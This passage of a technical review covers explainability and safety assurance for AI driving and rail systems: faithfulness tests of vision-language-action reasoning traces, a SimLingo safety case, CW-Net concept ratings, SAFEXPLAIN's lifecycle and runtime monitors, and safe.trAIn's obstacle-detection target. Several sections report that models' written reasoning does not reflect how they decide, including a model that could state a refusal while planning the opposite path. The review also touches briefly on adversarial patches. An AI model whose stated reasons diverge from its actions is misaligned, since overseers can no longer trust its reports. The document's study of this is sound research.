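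The meaning of a changed text is uncertain too. *Lost in Fog* reports that 98.9% of the changed texts differed in an action word or in the object they mentioned. In one case, a sentence about keeping distance from the vehicle ahead became "Keep lane to continue driving since no critical agent needs attention." However, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, analysed the same data and found that 71% of the changed texts kept the same category of action. The path also changed no more when the text was completely rewritten than when it was partly rewritten. A changed text is therefore a sign that the plan has probably changed, but it gives little idea of how much.

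### Editing the text

Fog might change the visual features that both the text and the path depend on, without the text influencing the path. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that their result is therefore correlational. Testing whether the text influences the path requires changing the text while keeping the images fixed.

Manalu and colleagues had AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo R1 and its successor Alpamayo 1.5 each write a reasoning trace, then replaced the trace with an edited version and had the model plan a path from that. One edit reversed the decision, changing a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian in a crosswalk to a statement that the way was clear. Other edits inserted a decision from a different scene, replaced the text with meaningless filler of the same length, or deleted it.

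A model might react to any change in wording, so the team also tested a paraphrase of each trace and subtracted its effect. For example, if reversing the decision in a trace moved the path by 0.5 metres and paraphrasing the trace moved it by 0.4 metres, only 0.1 metres would count as the effect of the changed meaning. In all four models, changing the meaning had a small effect compared with blanking out the cameras.

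Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, so an effect that is small by comparison could still matter on the road. Braking for a pedestrian in plain view despite a false sentence in the trace is also not obviously a fault, since a car that followed the sentence would be more dangerous. But the result does undermine using the sentence to explain why the car braked. It also suggests how to interpret *Lost in Fog*, which used the same model, Alpamayo R1. The model's text and path often change together when the images change, but changing the text alone affects the path much less.

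In *Lost in Fog*, however, the model's average path error was 11.8% lower when it wrote a trace than when it was prevented from writing one, and lane changes benefited most. This shows that writing something helps, but not that the trace's meaning matters. The extra tokens give the model more computation, and a model trained to write first may work badly when it cannot. Priyadershi and Frtunikj accept that a stronger test would need controls such as dummy text of matching length.

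In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Gammelli and Pavone (2026) call reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects how the model decides. In their human evaluation of a driving model, better reasoning did not consistently go with better paths. They then trained a planner to reason more faithfully, improving faithfulness by 18% over one existing training method but only 4% over the current state of the art. Developers may therefore be able to bring a model's stated reasons closer to how it decides.

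In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, ten of them built for driving, which objects in a scene affected the car and what would have happened if something had been different, such as a green light being red. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered well were no better at adjusting their paths to hypothetical changes like this. With so few models, the comparison could easily miss a moderate correlation, but it does not support the idea that a model with good explanations also plans well.

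### A safety case for SimLingo

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) shows how a safety case can include language. Its example is SimLingo, a research model that drives by camera in the CARLA simulator, follows a user's instructions and comments on its driving. Instructions create a new kind of hazard, because a passenger might tell the car to reverse when someone is standing behind it.

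The team began with a hazard analysis of five functions: processing the camera images, reaching the destination, providing commentary that fits the driving situation, aligning the "action space", and rejecting dangerous instructions. They examined these functions in nine situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. They also extended the usual method to record what should happen when an instruction is safe, because a car that rejected every instruction would not reach its destination. They then turned the functions into claims in the safety case.

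The claim about commentary is based directly on the model's language output. An assessor could check it by comparing the commentary with the scene, but this would test only whether the commentary is plausible, not whether it accurately reflects the model's decision process.

The claims about instructions depend mainly on language as an input. Yu and colleagues provide two reusable templates, one for arguing that the system rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts suitable ones. Each template divides its claim by situation, so a developer has to argue separately that the car rejects a dangerous instruction at an intersection and that it rejects one while overtaking. The evidence has to come from the path the model plans. A written refusal would be weak evidence, because a model could write that it will not reverse and then plan a path backwards.

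Developers using the method search the system's documentation for evidence to support the lowest-level claims. The paper demonstrates how to construct the argument but describes no new experiment on how often SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions or whether its commentary matches its actions. SMIRK's safety case, by contrast, included numerical limits and reported results against them. The top claim, that SimLingo is "sufficiently safe to use", applies only in the simulator, where one stated reason for accepting safe instructions is to avoid penalty points. Yu and colleagues leave templates for explainability to future work.

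### Concepts that determine the path

Researchers at MIT and the driverless car company Motional avoided the gap between text and path by making the explanation part of the decision. *Nature* published their work in September 2026, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, a 2024 preprint by Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, describes the method, called CW-Net.

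Motional's original planner generates several candidate paths, scores each for how closely it resembles human driving, and picks the one with the highest score. CW-Net replaces the final scoring layer with two new ones. The first rates each candidate on concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", and the second calculates the score from those ratings alone. The team trained the new layers to recognise labelled situations and to choose the same paths as the original planner, and left the rest of the network unchanged. A dashboard shows the driver the concept ratings for the chosen path.

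The ratings are therefore a cause of the choice, whereas a VLA's trace cannot be assumed to be one. Writing on Motional's behalf, Tomov (2026) draws this contrast with natural-language explanations in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*. But the guarantee covers only the choice among the candidates, not how the planner generated them. It also doesn't ensure that a concept means what its label suggests. In the preprint's tests, the concept classifier had an average precision of 23%, so most of the concepts it flagged were wrong. Driving performance stayed within 1% of the original planner's.

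Kenny and colleagues tried the system in a real car on a closed course, with a safety driver. In one test the car repeatedly stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The dashboard showed a high rating for "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place.

Another test is more relevant to an assessor. The car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but the cyclist rating stayed below 1%. The team found that the planner lacked suitable input about cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit this one. A separate rule-based system had stopped the car. A test report would have recorded only passes, but the explanation exposed a serious fault in the planner. The driver had already become more cautious and was engaging self-driving mode at lower speeds.

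The team also described the track events to 120 people online. Those who saw CW-Net's explanations agreed less with the driver's mistaken first impression than those who saw generic ones (average ratings of 3.4 and 5.5). The explanations can therefore correct a mistaken belief, but the researchers already knew in every case that the belief was wrong. With a precision of 23%, the dashboard might also lead drivers to abandon correct beliefs, which the team did not test. According to MIT News, larger online studies using real driving situations from Las Vegas found that the explanations helped people predict what the car would do.

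### Warnings, records and approval

A changed trace is hard to use as a warning while driving, because *Lost in Fog* compared each degraded image with a clean version of the same scene, which a car on the road does not have. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing traces from successive moments instead, or training a small model to recognise suspicious ones, but they have tested neither. Alpamayo R1 also took 8 to 15 seconds per scene on their hardware, longer than the 6.4 seconds that each path covers. CW-Net's numerical ratings are available in real time, but a monitor built on them would inherit their errors.

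A trace is easy to store and may suggest where accident investigators should look. Investigators should not treat it as a reliable account of events, because Alpamayo R1 writes that the lane is clear with much the same confidence whether the images are clean or corrupted. They can learn more by rerunning the model. Manalu and colleagues erased objects named in the traces from the camera images, along with their shadows and reflections, to see whether the text and path changed. The same technique could show whether a parked van mentioned in a trace had affected the car's path. Investigators would need the model's random seed as well as the usual records, since the model may write a different trace on each run.

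Traces are weakest as evidence before approval. They satisfy only three of the 19 criteria in Priyadershi and colleagues' rubric, and Priyadershi and Frtunikj note that automotive safety standards do not yet cover VLA planners. A developer could still use a trace to support a claim that passengers receive understandable information. To use it as evidence of why the car acts, the developer would have to show, for that model, that changing the meaning of the text changes the path, and that removing the object named in the text changes both the text and the path. Experiments so far suggest that the first condition would be hard to meet with current models.

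## The SAFEXPLAIN project and its automotive demonstrator

Heat maps and reasoning traces are accounts of why a network gave a particular output. SAFEXPLAIN, a research project the European Union funded from October 2022 to September 2025, put much of its effort into two related problems: how to develop networks in a way that an assessor can follow, and how to detect in operation when the rest of the system should not rely on the network. Its engineers tried the same approach in a car, a train and a spacecraft.

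The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) coordinated the project, according to insideHPC's *BSC’s SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025). AIKO's *SAFEXPLAIN* lists the other five partners.

| Partner | Main contribution |
|---|---|
| BSC, a public research centre | Coordination, and redundant copies of networks |
| Ikerlan, a Spanish technology centre | AI-FSM, an extended safety lifecycle |
| RISE, Sweden's state research institutes | EXPLib, a library of explanation methods |
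| exida Development, a functional safety firm | A catalogue of scenarios and triggering conditions |
| NavInfo Europe, a mapping and driving software company | The car case |
| AIKO, a space software company | The spacecraft case |

Jon Perez-Cerrolaza and Jaume Abella, whose survey contrasts specification-driven with data-driven development, both worked on the project.

### AI-FSM: fitting a network into the safety lifecycle

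Companies that build safety-critical systems follow functional safety management (FSM) procedures for planning, carrying out, documenting and reviewing the safety work. FSM usually follows the V-model. AI development "crashes head-on" with that process, according to HiPEAC's *Towards functional safety management for AI-based critical systems*, a summary of a webinar by two Ikerlan engineers.

AI-FSM is an annex that a company applies together with its conventional FSM, and its lifecycle starts from the V-model and adds the phases that AI needs (SAFEXPLAIN, *AI-FSM*, 2024). Keeping the conventional FSM is practical because most of the software in a car is still conventional and carmakers already have approved procedures for it.

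The additions cover training and validation data, the training process, and inference (running the trained model in operation). CORDIS's *Safe and Explainable Critical Embedded Systems Based on AI*, the EU's public record of the project, lists these subjects for the lifecycle. To see how they connect, suppose a carmaker's hazard analysis leads to the requirement that the car detect pedestrians up to 50 metres away when the sun is low. Engineers break this down in the usual way until they can state what the network has to do. The work might then continue as follows.

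- **Data.** The engineers turn the requirement into a specification for images. It states how many images must show a low sun, at what distances people must appear, and how to check the labels. They keep the validation images apart from the training images, so that the network cannot score well by memorising them.
- **Training.** They choose a type of network, train it, and record the settings and the exact version of the data. If the network misses too many people against the sun, they may have to return to the data phase, because longer training cannot make up for situations that the images leave out.
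- **Inference.** They move the network to the car's computer, which often means storing its weights with fewer digits, and confirm that it still meets the requirement and runs fast enough. They also install the checks that will run beside it on the road.

The engineers then rejoin the right arm of the V and test the network as part of the whole car.

Those tests require a list of situations, which exida Development compiled for each of the three domains and released as *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025). Each scenario describes how the function should work in a particular situation. A catalogue like this can link the stages of the lifecycle, since an entry for low sun can specify both the images to collect and the test to run at the end. An assessor could then look for entries that have a test but no matching training data, or the reverse. The catalogue cannot include triggering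 conditions that nobody thought of, but explanation methods might help find them.

### Explanation methods in the lifecycle

HiPEAC's *Explainable AI for systems with functional safety requirements* calls the project's aim "explainability by design", meaning that developers plan for explanations from the start instead of adding them to a finished network. The project's tool for this is *EXPLib*, an open-source Python library from RISE with contributions from Ikerlan and AIKO. It collects existing explanation methods, mainly for computer vision, and describes how their results can support activities in the AI-FSM lifecycle.

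Linking the methods to the lifecycle is useful because a heat map serves a different purpose in each phase. In the data phase, maps from a trial network might show that it detects people in low sun mostly by their long shadows, and the engineers would then order more images of people without visible shadows. In the training phase, engineers could compare the maps of two candidate networks and record why they rejected one. That record is part of the safety case, so the maps would first need to pass a fidelity test on those two networks.

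RISE goes further and presents the library as a way to ensure that data and models are "transparent, traceable, and compliant" with AI-FSM and, through it, with the safety standards. This claim is too strong, because a developer could run every method in the library on a poor network and learn only that the maps look plausible. Compliance depends on which claim each result supports and how well, and a library cannot determine either.

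RISE warns that EXPLib depends on many other open-source projects, and that its users therefore rely on the stability and security of those projects. ISO 26262 requires carmakers to justify their confidence in the software tools they use for safety work. If a heat map counts as evidence, a change in one of the open-source projects could alter the heat map even if the network stayed the same, so the developer would need to record the version of every component that produced it.

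### Three questions during operation

Even a well-developed network may receive images on the road that it is not suited to. SAFEXPLAIN therefore designed its runtime supervision around three questions, which CORDIS describes. The examples of the dog and the overlapping objects come from the project.

| Question | Example | What might remove the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Is the input unlike the training data? | A dog appears before a network trained only on people | Training images of dogs |
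| Can the model be trusted on this input? | The training data included people with umbrellas, but the network learned them badly | A better network, or more emphasis on such images |
| Does the input hold enough information? | Two objects overlap in the image | Another camera angle or sensor, or a moment's wait |

The division is useful because the three cases need different remedies. Retraining, for example, cannot help the network detect a person hidden behind a van. The network's confidence cannot be used to tell the cases apart, because it can be high in all of them. A network trained only on people may well label the dog a person with a confidence of 0.95.

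### Anomaly detectors on inputs, activations and outputs

DLLib, a toolkit that SAFEXPLAIN (2025) released for networks that process images, addresses the first question with variational autoencoders. Like the autoencoder in SMIRK, these networks compress an image into a short code and rebuild it. A variational autoencoder assigns each image a spread of possible codes instead of a single one, and its training pulls these spreads towards a common standard shape. A typical anomaly score has two parts:

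$$A(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z \mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\bigr)$$

Here x is the image and x̂ is the rebuilt version, so the first part measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilt it. In the second part, q(z|x) is the spread of codes for this image, p(z) is the standard shape, and KL measures how far apart they are. Ordinary images should score low on both parts. Engineers set a threshold using images they consider normal, and the supervisor flags any image that scores above it.

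DLLib applies such detectors at three points in the main network, and each can catch problems that the others miss.

A detector at the input can identify mud on the lens or a failing camera before the main network runs. It can also flag a pink sunset that doesn't affect pedestrian detection, because it measures only how unusual the image is.

**Activations** are the numbers that the main network computes in its middle layers. A detector that monitors them works with information closer to what the network uses. It might flag a person in a carnival costume because the pixels, though individually ordinary, together produce an unfamiliar pattern of activations. It might also not flag the sunset if the main network has learned to ignore the colour of the sky.

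A detector that checks the network's output can flag a pedestrian taller than a lamp post or one floating above the horizon. It is of little use against the more dangerous hazard of a missed pedestrian, because when the network misses the only person in view, its output looks like normal output for an empty road.

All three detectors are themselves neural networks and can fail too. An autoencoder sometimes rebuilds unfamiliar images quite well, as SMIRK's did with plain cylinders at close range. A safety case that relies on the detectors therefore needs evidence about their misses as well as their false alarms.

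### Uncertainty estimates

Engineers can approach the other two questions by running several predictions and comparing them. Uncertainty here has a standard measure, entropy, in which one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If several copies of a network give probabilities p₁ to pₙ that a person is present, with average p̄, then

$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i) + D$$

The left side is the total uncertainty. The sum is the average uncertainty within each copy, and D is the remainder, which comes from disagreement between copies. Two invented cases, each with two copies, have the same average prediction.

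| Case | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Average | Uncertainty within copies | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two figures overlap | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Badly learned umbrella | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |

In the overlap case, both copies give uncertain predictions, which suggests that the image lacks the necessary information. In the umbrella case, each copy's prediction is almost certain but the two predictions conflict, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. A supervisor that received only the average prediction could not distinguish the two cases.

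The interpretation works best if the copies are separately trained networks. DLLib also gets varied predictions with less effort by running one network on several versions of the image, each transformed in a way that leaves its meaning unchanged. But these predictions can agree and all be wrong, because anything the network failed to learn can affect them all.

### A network that can decline to answer

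The project also tried training a second network to predict when the first will fail. Aldomà, Brando and colleagues (2024), in *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles*, tested this on photographs of 43 types of German road sign, using 35,209 for training and 12,630 for testing.

A checker network estimates the probability that the classifier will label each photograph correctly. If the estimate is above a threshold of at least 0.9, the system uses the classifier's answer. Otherwise, the photograph goes to another classifier, which was trained on the images the earlier checker rejected and has its own checker. If no estimate passes the threshold after three rounds, the system gives no answer, and the car can take a precaution such as slowing down or pointing its lights at the sign.

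| Arrangement | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier alone | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| First classifier with its checker | 52.7% | 5.5% | 41.7% |
| All three classifiers with checkers | 64.1% | 7.9% | 28.0% |
| All three, with the last one forced to answer | 67.3% | 32.7% | 0% |

The large drop in errors comes almost entirely from the first checker. The other two classifiers classify 1,739 of the images it rejected. They get 1,436 right and 303 wrong, an error rate of 17%, compared with 9.5% for the answers the first checker accepted. They make the system more useful but slightly less safe, and a developer would have to decide whether that trade-off is worthwhile for a given function.

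The full system declined 3,533 images, of which the first classifier alone would have read 937 correctly. If the precaution is to slow down, the car would slow down for many signs it could have read.

Even though the system could decline to answer, 11% of the answers it gave were wrong, which is far too many for a safety function. Aldomà and colleagues used very small classifiers, and good networks passed 99% accuracy on this data set more than a decade ago. The method works with any classifier, but these results provide little evidence of how well a checker would predict the rare errors of a strong one. Those errors may be harder to predict because the checker would have so few examples to learn from.

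### Diverse redundant copies

Safety engineers have long guarded against hardware faults by running the same calculation two or three times. With two copies, a mismatch reveals a fault, and with three, the system can use the majority result. The results of conventional software should match to the last bit. Exact matching does not suit a neural network that processes camera images if the copies deliberately differ, because one may detect a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.88 and another the same pedestrian with 0.84, in a box two pixels further left.

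*Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* (Caro, Brando and Abella, 2024) proposes comparing the meaning of the outputs instead. The copies might count as agreeing if both find a person in roughly the same place with a confidence above a set level. Each copy receives a slightly different version of the image, for example with a little random noise. The differences should not change the correct answer, but they change the calculations, so a hardware fault is unlikely to corrupt every copy in the same way. The scheme can also catch some of the network's own errors, when a little noise is enough to remove a detection. It needs no special hardware, and BSC has published a tool for making the image changes, *Safexplain DIVRED*.

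How much this helps against the network's own errors depends on how often the copies fail together. Suppose each copy misses a pedestrian in 1% of images. If the misses were independent, at least two of the three copies would miss the same person in about one image in 3,400. If half of the misses affected all three copies at once, the majority would be wrong in at least one image in 200, which is at best half the error rate of a single copy. Shared misses are probably common, because the copies use the same weights and a little noise does not remove the effect of a low sun. The scheme is therefore more convincing against hardware faults than against triggering conditions. Running the network three times also takes three times the computing power or a lower frame rate.

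### From scores to alarms

All of these checks produce a score for each image, and engineers have to decide what score should change what the car does. Suppose they set the threshold so that 1% of normal images exceed it. At ten images a second, this gives a false alarm every ten seconds on average. A driver would soon ignore such warnings, and a car that braked every time would endanger the traffic behind it.

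An obvious remedy is to require three flags in a row. If the images were independent, the probability of three consecutive false flags would be 0.01³, or one in a million. At ten images per second, that would mean about one false alarm every 28 hours of driving.

But successive images are not independent. Suppose that after a false flag, the next image has a 90% chance of a false flag too, while the overall rate remains 1%. False flags then come in runs that average ten images, and a new run starts about every 100 seconds. Since 81% of the runs (0.9 × 0.9) reach three images, the car gets a false alarm about every two minutes, roughly 800 times as often as it would if the images were independent.

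The rule also makes the supervisor slower and less sensitive. The third image arrives 0.2 seconds after the first, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres. If the detector flags each bad image with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, the supervisor has only a 51% chance of catching a problem that lasts three images. Engineers who want to claim a false alarm rate should measure it on long, continuous drives, because a test on shuffled single images would hide runs of consecutive false alarms.

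### Whether supervision explains anything

An anomaly score of 7.3 does not meet the definition of an explanation in TR 5469, because it does not express the important factors behind a result. It shows that something is unusual, but not what is unusual or why the network found or missed a person.

Together, though, the scores can support a rough diagnosis. If the input detector raises a flag, engineers would check the camera and the weather. If the input looks normal but the copies disagree, they would suspect a gap in what the network learned. This explains why the system should distrust an output, which may be more useful during a drive than explaining the output itself. Kuznietsov and colleagues also count monitoring as part of explainable driving, and define an explainable monitoring system as a bridge between the users and the automated vehicle. Their framework includes a monitor that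 verifies pedestrian detections.

DLLib's surrogate model comes closest to an explanation in the ordinary sense. SAFEXPLAIN describes it as a lightweight, feature-based alternative to deep detectors, so people may be able to follow how it reaches a result. Its use as evidence depends on how engineers train it. If they train it to imitate the main network, it can help explain that network's outputs, but it will tend to copy the network's mistakes, which makes it a poor independent check. If they train it directly on labelled images, its agreement with the main network is better evidence that a pedestrian is there, but its features explain only its own decision. A safety case that used one surrogate for both purposes would need to address this conflict.

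### How the architecture depends on the network's role

The checks a system needs depend on how much it relies on the network. SAFEXPLAIN distinguishes three roles for the network, similar to the usage levels of TR 5469. The examples and consequences in the table are illustrative.

| Role of the network | Example | If the network fails | What the architecture needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives extra information related to safety | The network warns of a busy crossing, while a conventional radar system does the braking | The driver loses a warning | Separation, so that the network cannot disturb the braking |
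| Influences safety decisions | Fixed rules combine the network's detections with radar | The car may brake late or needlessly | Supervision, and rules that can discount the network |
| Carries out the safety function | Only the network can find the pedestrian | The car may hit someone | Diverse redundancy, strong supervision and a safe fallback |

In the top row, the engineers can base most of the safety argument on conventional software. In the middle row, the argument also depends on the supervisor, because the rules need a signal for when to discount a detection. In the bottom row, discounting the network's output still leaves the car unable to tell whether someone is in the road, so it needs a safe response, such as slowing down early enough to stop within the distance it can check by other means.

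The project built a small common system, the Core Demo, to try out its technology before the full cases. insideHPC reports that it illustrates a pattern in which AI influences decisions without solely determining them, which is the middle role. SAFEXPLAIN (2025) released the demo's software as an open package, with separate blocks for supervision, the decision function, diagnostics and safety control, and "toy" examples from the three domains. Developers can replace each block, so the same structure can serve a car, a train or a spacecraft.

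### The car demonstrator

AIODP's *Enabling self-driving cars to use advanced-AI functionalities safely* (2023) describes NavInfo Europe's original plan for a car that would detect road users, estimate their distance, predict their paths and avoid collisions. SAFEXPLAIN's *DS3.1 Automotive Safety Demonstration* (2025) presents the finished system, which drives in the CARLA simulator and consists of separate programs called nodes. A camera image passes through them roughly as follows.

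1. A bridge passes the image from the simulator to the other nodes.
2. The Perception node detects the lane and the objects in it.
3. The Supervision node monitors the quality of the perception and looks for anomalies.
4. The Decision node applies fixed rules to combine the information, and decides whether to issue a collision warning or brake.
5. The Controller turns the decision into commands for the simulated car.
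6. The Overlay node draws the detections, warnings and system status on a screen.

The project's middleware starts the nodes in the right order and monitors their health, so it can detect when the Perception node has crashed, which is a functional safety problem. The Supervision node is meant for SOTIF problems, in which the Perception node runs normally but performs badly.

The system's behaviour can be only partly explained. The Decision node follows fixed rules, so an engineer can trace exactly why the car braked, for example because an object was in its lane and too close, but not why the Perception node marked the object. The overlay shows what the system detected and decided, which helps with debugging but does little to explain the behaviour.

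Like a safety bag, the rules cannot act on a pedestrian the Perception node misses unless another sensor reports the person or the Supervision node raises a flag. If the camera is the only source, the network effectively carries out the safety function, even though conventional code makes the final decision. A developer who copied this design would have to determine whether the network has this role before choosing an architecture from the table.

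The release describes what each node does but gives no rates of collision, missed detection or false alarm. It therefore shows that engineers can assemble the parts into a working system, but not how safely that system drives. To test the supervision, engineers could run each scenario in exida Development's catalogue twice, with and without the Supervision node active, and count the collisions and needless stops. Even good results would not carry over directly to the road, because an anomaly detector trained on CARLA's images would probably flag every real street. Engineers would have to retrain it and set new thresholds.

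### Attacks and natural anomalies

Glare and mud are accidental, but someone could also alter a scene on purpose in an adversarial attack, for example with a printed patch that makes a network fail to detect a person. An anomaly detector may flag both, although they call for different responses. The car can slow down after glare and wait for a better image, whereas after an attack it should stop relying on the camera, and the manufacturer may need to send a warning to every car with the same network.

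Robert Lowe of RISE, Maria Ulan and colleagues addressed this problem in *Differentiating Adversarial Attacks from Natural Sensory Anomalies in Object Detection*, a paper for a European machine learning conference in 2025. CORDIS lists it among the project's publications. Caro, Brando and Abella also published a paper that year on using image transformations to make attacks less effective. An attacker usually tunes an attack to exact pixel values, so a small change to the image may spoil it. Transformations are less likely to help against a patch designed to work from many angles and in different light.

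Telling attacks from natural anomalies is difficult mainly because attacks are rare. Suppose one anomaly in 10,000 is an attack, and a classifier classifies 99% of each kind correctly. Among 10,000 anomalies, it would probably identify the one attack but also label about 100 natural anomalies as attacks, so only about 1% of its attack warnings would be real. A manufacturer could still use such a classifier to choose which recordings to examine, but a car that treated every warning as an attack would nearly always be responding to a natural anomaly.

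### Who has assessed the lifecycle

The project states in its report on the period to March 2024 that "relevant entities in the domain" had assessed its safety lifecycle positively. The report does not identify these entities or describe what they examined, so a developer cannot present this to an assessor as approval.

In December 2025, *Alignment and complementarity between AI-FSM and ASPICE MLE* used the project's train demonstrator to compare AI-FSM with the machine learning processes in Automotive SPICE (ASPICE), a scheme that carmakers use to rate how well their suppliers develop software. The paper found the two lifecycles strongly compatible, with some warnings and limitations. It adds that a full comparison would have to cover individual practices and the contents of the documents they produce, not just the high-level processes. The result is useful for a supplier that already works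 to ASPICE. But ASPICE rates the development process, so a good rating does not mean that the product is acceptably safe.

Independence is a further concern. Carlo Donzella, chief executive of exida Development, is a principal ASPICE assessor. HiPEAC's *Making certifiable AI a reality for critical systems* (2025) notes that he was also a team leader in SAFEXPLAIN, and he co-wrote the paper that introduced AI-FSM. His expertise probably improved the lifecycle, but his involvement means that his firm could not assess it independently.

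Formal certification of AI development has since begun elsewhere. In August 2026, TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced its first certification under ISO/PAS 8800, for the management processes of the research and development centre of Dongfeng, a Chinese carmaker. An equivalent certificate for a company that used AI-FSM would also cover the company's processes, so it would still have to make a separate case for each pedestrian detector it put on the road.

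## Obstacle detection for driverless trains

Driverless metros have carried passengers for years, but on closed lines where people and fallen trees are rarely on the track. Regional trains run through open country, so their drivers have to watch for both. Röhrig (2025), in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, reports that no known obstacle detector fully replaces the driver for this task. Röhrig works for TÜV Rheinland, one of three assessment companies in the German research project safe.trAIn.

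A driverless train must detect obstacles much further ahead than a car. At 100 km/h, a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 55 metres, while a train braking at 0.9 m/s² needs about 430 metres and cannot steer around an obstacle. The safe.trAIn project required a detection range of 600 metres, according to TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*. With the same camera, a person at that distance covers about one fifty-sixth as many pixels as at 80 metres, so Grad-CAM's coarseness is an even bigger problem than on roads.

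The fixed track makes one part of the task easier, because a digital map can show where the train will go. But regional trains meet dangerous obstacles less than once a year, so there are few real images to train on. If most available pictures of people on the track show workers in orange vests, a network might learn to detect the vest and miss a child in a grey coat.

### Rail standards and approval

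European railway engineers work mainly to three standards. EN 50126 covers the lifecycle of a railway system, EN 50129 covers the safety case for electronic signalling systems, and EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023, covers software. Röhrig finds that the first two apply unchanged to the train as a whole, even if some components use AI. EN 50716, however, marks AI and machine learning as "not recommended" at every level from SIL 1 to SIL 4. The reason, given in an annex, is that no generally accepted practice exists for verifying such software.

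A developer may use a technique that is "not recommended" by giving a justification specific to the application, though Röhrig warns that a neural network would also fail many of the standard's other requirements on activities and documents. The developer can borrow measures from TR 5469 or adapt ISO/PAS 8800, but has to prove each time that they are effective enough for the SIL. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* lists the tolerable rate for SIL 1 as between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, falling tenfold with each level to between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ for SIL 4. On the Copenhagen metro, door control is SIL 3 and speed control is SIL 4.

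EU law also prescribes a common safety method for assessing the risk of a significant change to the railway, and an independent body checks the result. The developer can follow established codes of practice, compare the new system with one already accepted, or estimate the risk explicitly. The EU Agency for Railways then authorises vehicles that will run in several countries. If a vehicle will run in only one country, the applicant can choose the national authority instead.

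Parts of this process already work for driverless trains. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain InnoTrans Handbook* (2026) describes a project on trains that start up, drive and park themselves. The project's engineers developed the requirements and architecture under phases 1 to 5 of EN 50126, and TÜV SÜD assessed them. Those phases come before component design and construction, so this work does not establish whether a trained detector is acceptable.

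### Ikerlan's train in SAFEXPLAIN

Ikerlan's case in the SAFEXPLAIN project was a fully autonomous train. SAFEXPLAIN's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023) describes the safety function, in which neural networks find people and obstacles on the track and in the way of the doors, and estimate their positions. Conventional safety software works with the networks to keep the train from hitting obstacles or injuring passengers. Ikerlan simulated the inputs and outputs of these programs because buying sensors and rebuilding the rest of a train was outside the project's scope.

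Detecting people on the track and detecting them in the doors are very different problems for a safety case. If someone stands in a closing doorway ten times a day, a detector that misses 1% of these people will miss one every ten days on average. The same miss rate on the track would mean less than one miss per train in a century, because people are there far less often. Door images are also easy to collect, so engineers can measure the miss rate directly. For the track, they have to rely more on other evidence, which could include explanations.

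SAFEXPLAIN gave explanations two roles. The first is to help show certification authorities that the AI-based sensors are "properly trained and work as expected". This is a general claim about the detector, so a few selected heat maps would not be enough to support it. Heat maps that highlighted the vests of track workers would be evidence against it.

The second role is diagnosis while the train is running, as part of a redundant system. Each diagnosis concerns a single moment and has to arrive while the train still has room to stop. It also has to be partly independent of the detector, because when the detector misses a child, there is no detection to explain. SAFEXPLAIN built supervision components for all three of its domains, and these suit this role better than most explanation methods do.

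The 2023 description is a plan. It specifies no detection target and no explanation method, though Ikerlan could have used the project's library. In July 2025 the project demonstrated its common software on the spacecraft case. At the time, insideHPC reported that in rail the software would help detect anomalies in signalling or onboard diagnostics, a more modest task than stopping for a person. None of this shows that explanations made the detector safer or persuaded an assessor.

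### The safety target and architecture of safe.trAIn

The safe.trAIn project ran from January 2022 to March 2025 with 16 partners, led by Siemens. It worked on two safety functions, detecting people on the track and detecting objects heavy enough to endanger the passengers, such as trees, rocks and cars. The team started with detecting people because it could draw on data from the car industry.

For its target, the project compared the system with a human driver, one of the options under the common safety method. Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, cite a 1993 estimate that a driver errs with a probability of 1%. A risk analysis led to the same figure for the detector's probability of failure on demand (PFD), which is the share of dangerous obstacles it misses:

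$$\mathrm{PFD} = 1 - \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

TP is the number of obstacles the detector finds and FN the number it misses. Meller and colleagues equate this target with SIL 2. If a train meets exactly one obstacle a year, a PFD of 1% means one miss per train every 100 years, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, just outside the SIL 2 range. Trains meet obstacles less than once a year, so the classification is reasonable. SIL 2 is far less demanding than the 10⁻⁹ per hour often quoted for critical functions.

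Even so, the target is hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that the PFD is below 1%, engineers need 299 independent encounters without a miss. One train would take about three centuries to have that many, so the project relied heavily on simulation. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) concede in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* that the project could not show that the gap between synthetic and real images was harmless.

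An average failure rate can also hide a pattern in the failures. If one person in a hundred on the track is lying down, a network that misses everyone lying down and nobody else has a PFD of exactly 1%. A driver with the same error rate would presumably have more evenly spread mistakes. An explanation could reveal what the missed people have in common.

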